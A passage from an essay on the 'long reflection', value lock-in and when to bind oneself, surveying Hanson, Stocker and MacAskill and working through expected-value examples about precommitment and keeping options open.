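Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, doubts that a long reflection is possible. He argues that small choices by many people add up within decades to changes that nobody could reverse without enormous difficulty. To prevent such changes for centuries, humanity would need far stronger and more intrusive coordination than it needs to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Ord hopes that a bare minimum of binding international rules would make humanity safe, but Hanson thinks the reflection would take a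 world government. He adds that people would get used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could then keep it going forever.

Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity might have to make some irreversible choices before the long reflection begins. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or a single power with all the weapons, and whether to have either is a question the reflection should decide. The same problem applies to MacAskill's suggestion that people might first increase their own intelligence. Faster thinking could shorten the reflection, perhaps to a few days on a large enough computer, but people could still make irreversible mistakes while building it.

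Stocker also expects people to break the pause. A group that settles other stars first might gain so much that it won't wait for everyone else to finish thinking, and the more likely others are to break the pause, the less reason anyone has to keep it. If a hundred groups each independently had a one in a thousand chance of breaking the pause in any year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting ten years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting a hundred. Enforcing the pause might require an authoritarian government. A pause of 10,000 years would also span about 500 generations, most of whom would give up benefits for people they would never meet.

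Even a stable pause might not improve anyone's values. The essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* suggests that people who reason badly about the world suffer for it in war, trade and engineering, and that careful habits of thought carry over into ethics. Without such pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because people shun those who reject them. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get more only by taking it from others, and would have a motive to invent moral arguments for doing so. The essay grants that the proposal may not require an end to growth.

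War and trade don't reliably reward true moral beliefs, and they rewarded slaveholders for a long time, though the worry about bad incentives is reasonable. MacAskill has suggested that letting people move freely between societies and seeing where they go would give better feedback. The same essay objects that a society could attract people by living off its neighbours, and that capping each country's population, which MacAskill has also considered, would interfere with the test.

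One reader replies in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* that Hanson simply has different values, because he doesn't aim for a future that is good by present human standards. That may explain why he sees little to gain from the pause, but it doesn't answer his doubts about whether anyone could achieve or end it.

These objections are strongest against stopping all irreversible change. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. A thirty-year ban on creating new kinds of beings in large numbers would be one example. Someone might still break it, but people could go on trading, moving house and inventing things.

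MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general goal, viatopia. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* defines viatopia as a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares pursuing it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. Viatopia does not require a single worldwide pause, but people would still have to agree on what counts as being on track.

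### How values become entrenched

Waiting is pointless if someone else settles the matter first. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that events this century could settle which values shape the very distant future. It is largely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do.

Until now, people who wanted to control the future have died, their children have had other ideas, and their institutions have strayed from their purposes. MacAskill thinks technology could remove all three obstacles. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and keep copies of it in many places. The government could reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers could live indefinitely or copy themselves. People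 could also alter their own minds, and a religious zealot might use this to acquire a faith that no evidence could shake.

People could choose the values of the beings they create, which is the possibility most relevant to the agent. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who grow up without fully accepting their parents' views. If the agent designs new beings to agree with her, she loses critics who might have shown her she was wrong, and she can't treat the new beings' agreement as evidence that she was right.

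Power that is secure only for a while can become permanent. In MacAskill's example, a world government makes itself safe for 10 years, uses that time to make itself safe for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, and returned to it in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025). But longer periods are not enough. If the government has a 10% chance of falling in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of falling halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, it has an 81% chance of lasting forever. So the argument depends on whether rulers can keep reducing the risks they face, including risks that nobody has thought of. MacAskill expects advanced technology to help by making disasters and rebellions easier to predict and prevent.

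He also explains why well-meaning people might do the same. A democrat who leaves the future open risks a fascist takeover, so refusing to entrench her values can look reckless. A fascist can reason the same way about democracy. This reasoning doesn't depend on whose values are better, so an agent who expects her own to improve should be wary of it.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that such events could easily go either way and have very lasting effects, but finds no evidence that they would predictably make the future better or worse on average. Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances. Settling the matter by chance today ends the uncertainty but leaves the average at 50. Settling it early is worse only if people would choose better later. If later generations would choose the better future 70% of the time, settling it by chance today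 lowers the average from 70 to 50. The case against entrenchment therefore depends on the same hope as the case for waiting, that moral judgement will improve.

### Open options and open minds

An agent can keep all her options open and still gain nothing from them. If she puts off the decision about new beings for thirty years but has resolved never to change her mind, she will do what she would have done at the start, and the delay will be a pure loss. In the two-period example, waiting would still be worth 1.2, minus the losses from delay. She may instead become much wiser after she has created the beings, when she can do little except regret it.

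MacAskill's provisional list for viatopia includes, as separate aims, keeping a wide variety of futures possible and helping people reflect on their values and want to do so. A society could achieve either without the other. For example, a dictator might control enough resources to bring about almost any future, but never hear an argument against his own opinions.

Waiting is worthwhile because the agent's later choice will respond to reasons. She can keep an open mind without exposing it to every influence, and she may protect her ability to respond to reasons by avoiding flatterers or declining gifts from people who would profit from her decision.

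She needn't keep every option open either. If nearly all her moral views condemn an act, she loses little by making it impossible, and she removes the chance that a worse later self will do it. MacAskill's list also says that the institutions for reflection should be hard to overthrow, so some things must stay fixed to allow others to change. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of a 2026 interview, reports his comparison with the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions rather than a particular outcome. Fixing a process differs from fixing an outcome in degree, since any process favours some outcomes; for example, a rule that each person has one vote excludes beings who can't vote, such as hens.

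### When to bind oneself

Promises work only if the people who make them give up some options. The agent tells a friend she will come on Saturday, so he hires a van. Her promise would be useless to him if she kept the right to reconsider it on Friday night. She gives up the chance to learn more before deciding, but she can expect to learn very little about everyday promises in a week.

Binding oneself can also make sense when one expects temptation. Suppose the agent has been giving a tenth of her income to help animals, and thinks it 80% likely that she ought to continue. Continuing is worth 10 if she is right and −10 if she is wrong. If she binds herself, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If she leaves the choice open, she expects self-interest to make her stop half the time when she ought to continue, though she would also stop 90% of the time when she ought to stop. The expected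 value is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 3.8. She should therefore bind herself, even though there is a 20% chance that she ought to stop.

She may do better still with a way out that someone else controls. Suppose a trusted friend would release her in 60% of the cases where she ought to stop, and in only 5% of those where she ought to continue. The arrangement is then worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 6.8. Parfit's young Russian left himself no such way out. The friend's judgement matters as much as the agent's, and if the friend disliked animals, the arrangement could be worse than no commitment at all.

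Commitments are easiest to justify when they protect others from the agent's later indifference. If she does create beings of a new kind, they may need help for far longer than she can be sure of caring about them. She could first put enough money for their care into an irrevocable trust. The trustees should be free to learn what the beings need, because she will probably be wrong about much of it. Neither she nor the trustees should be allowed to spend the money on anything else.
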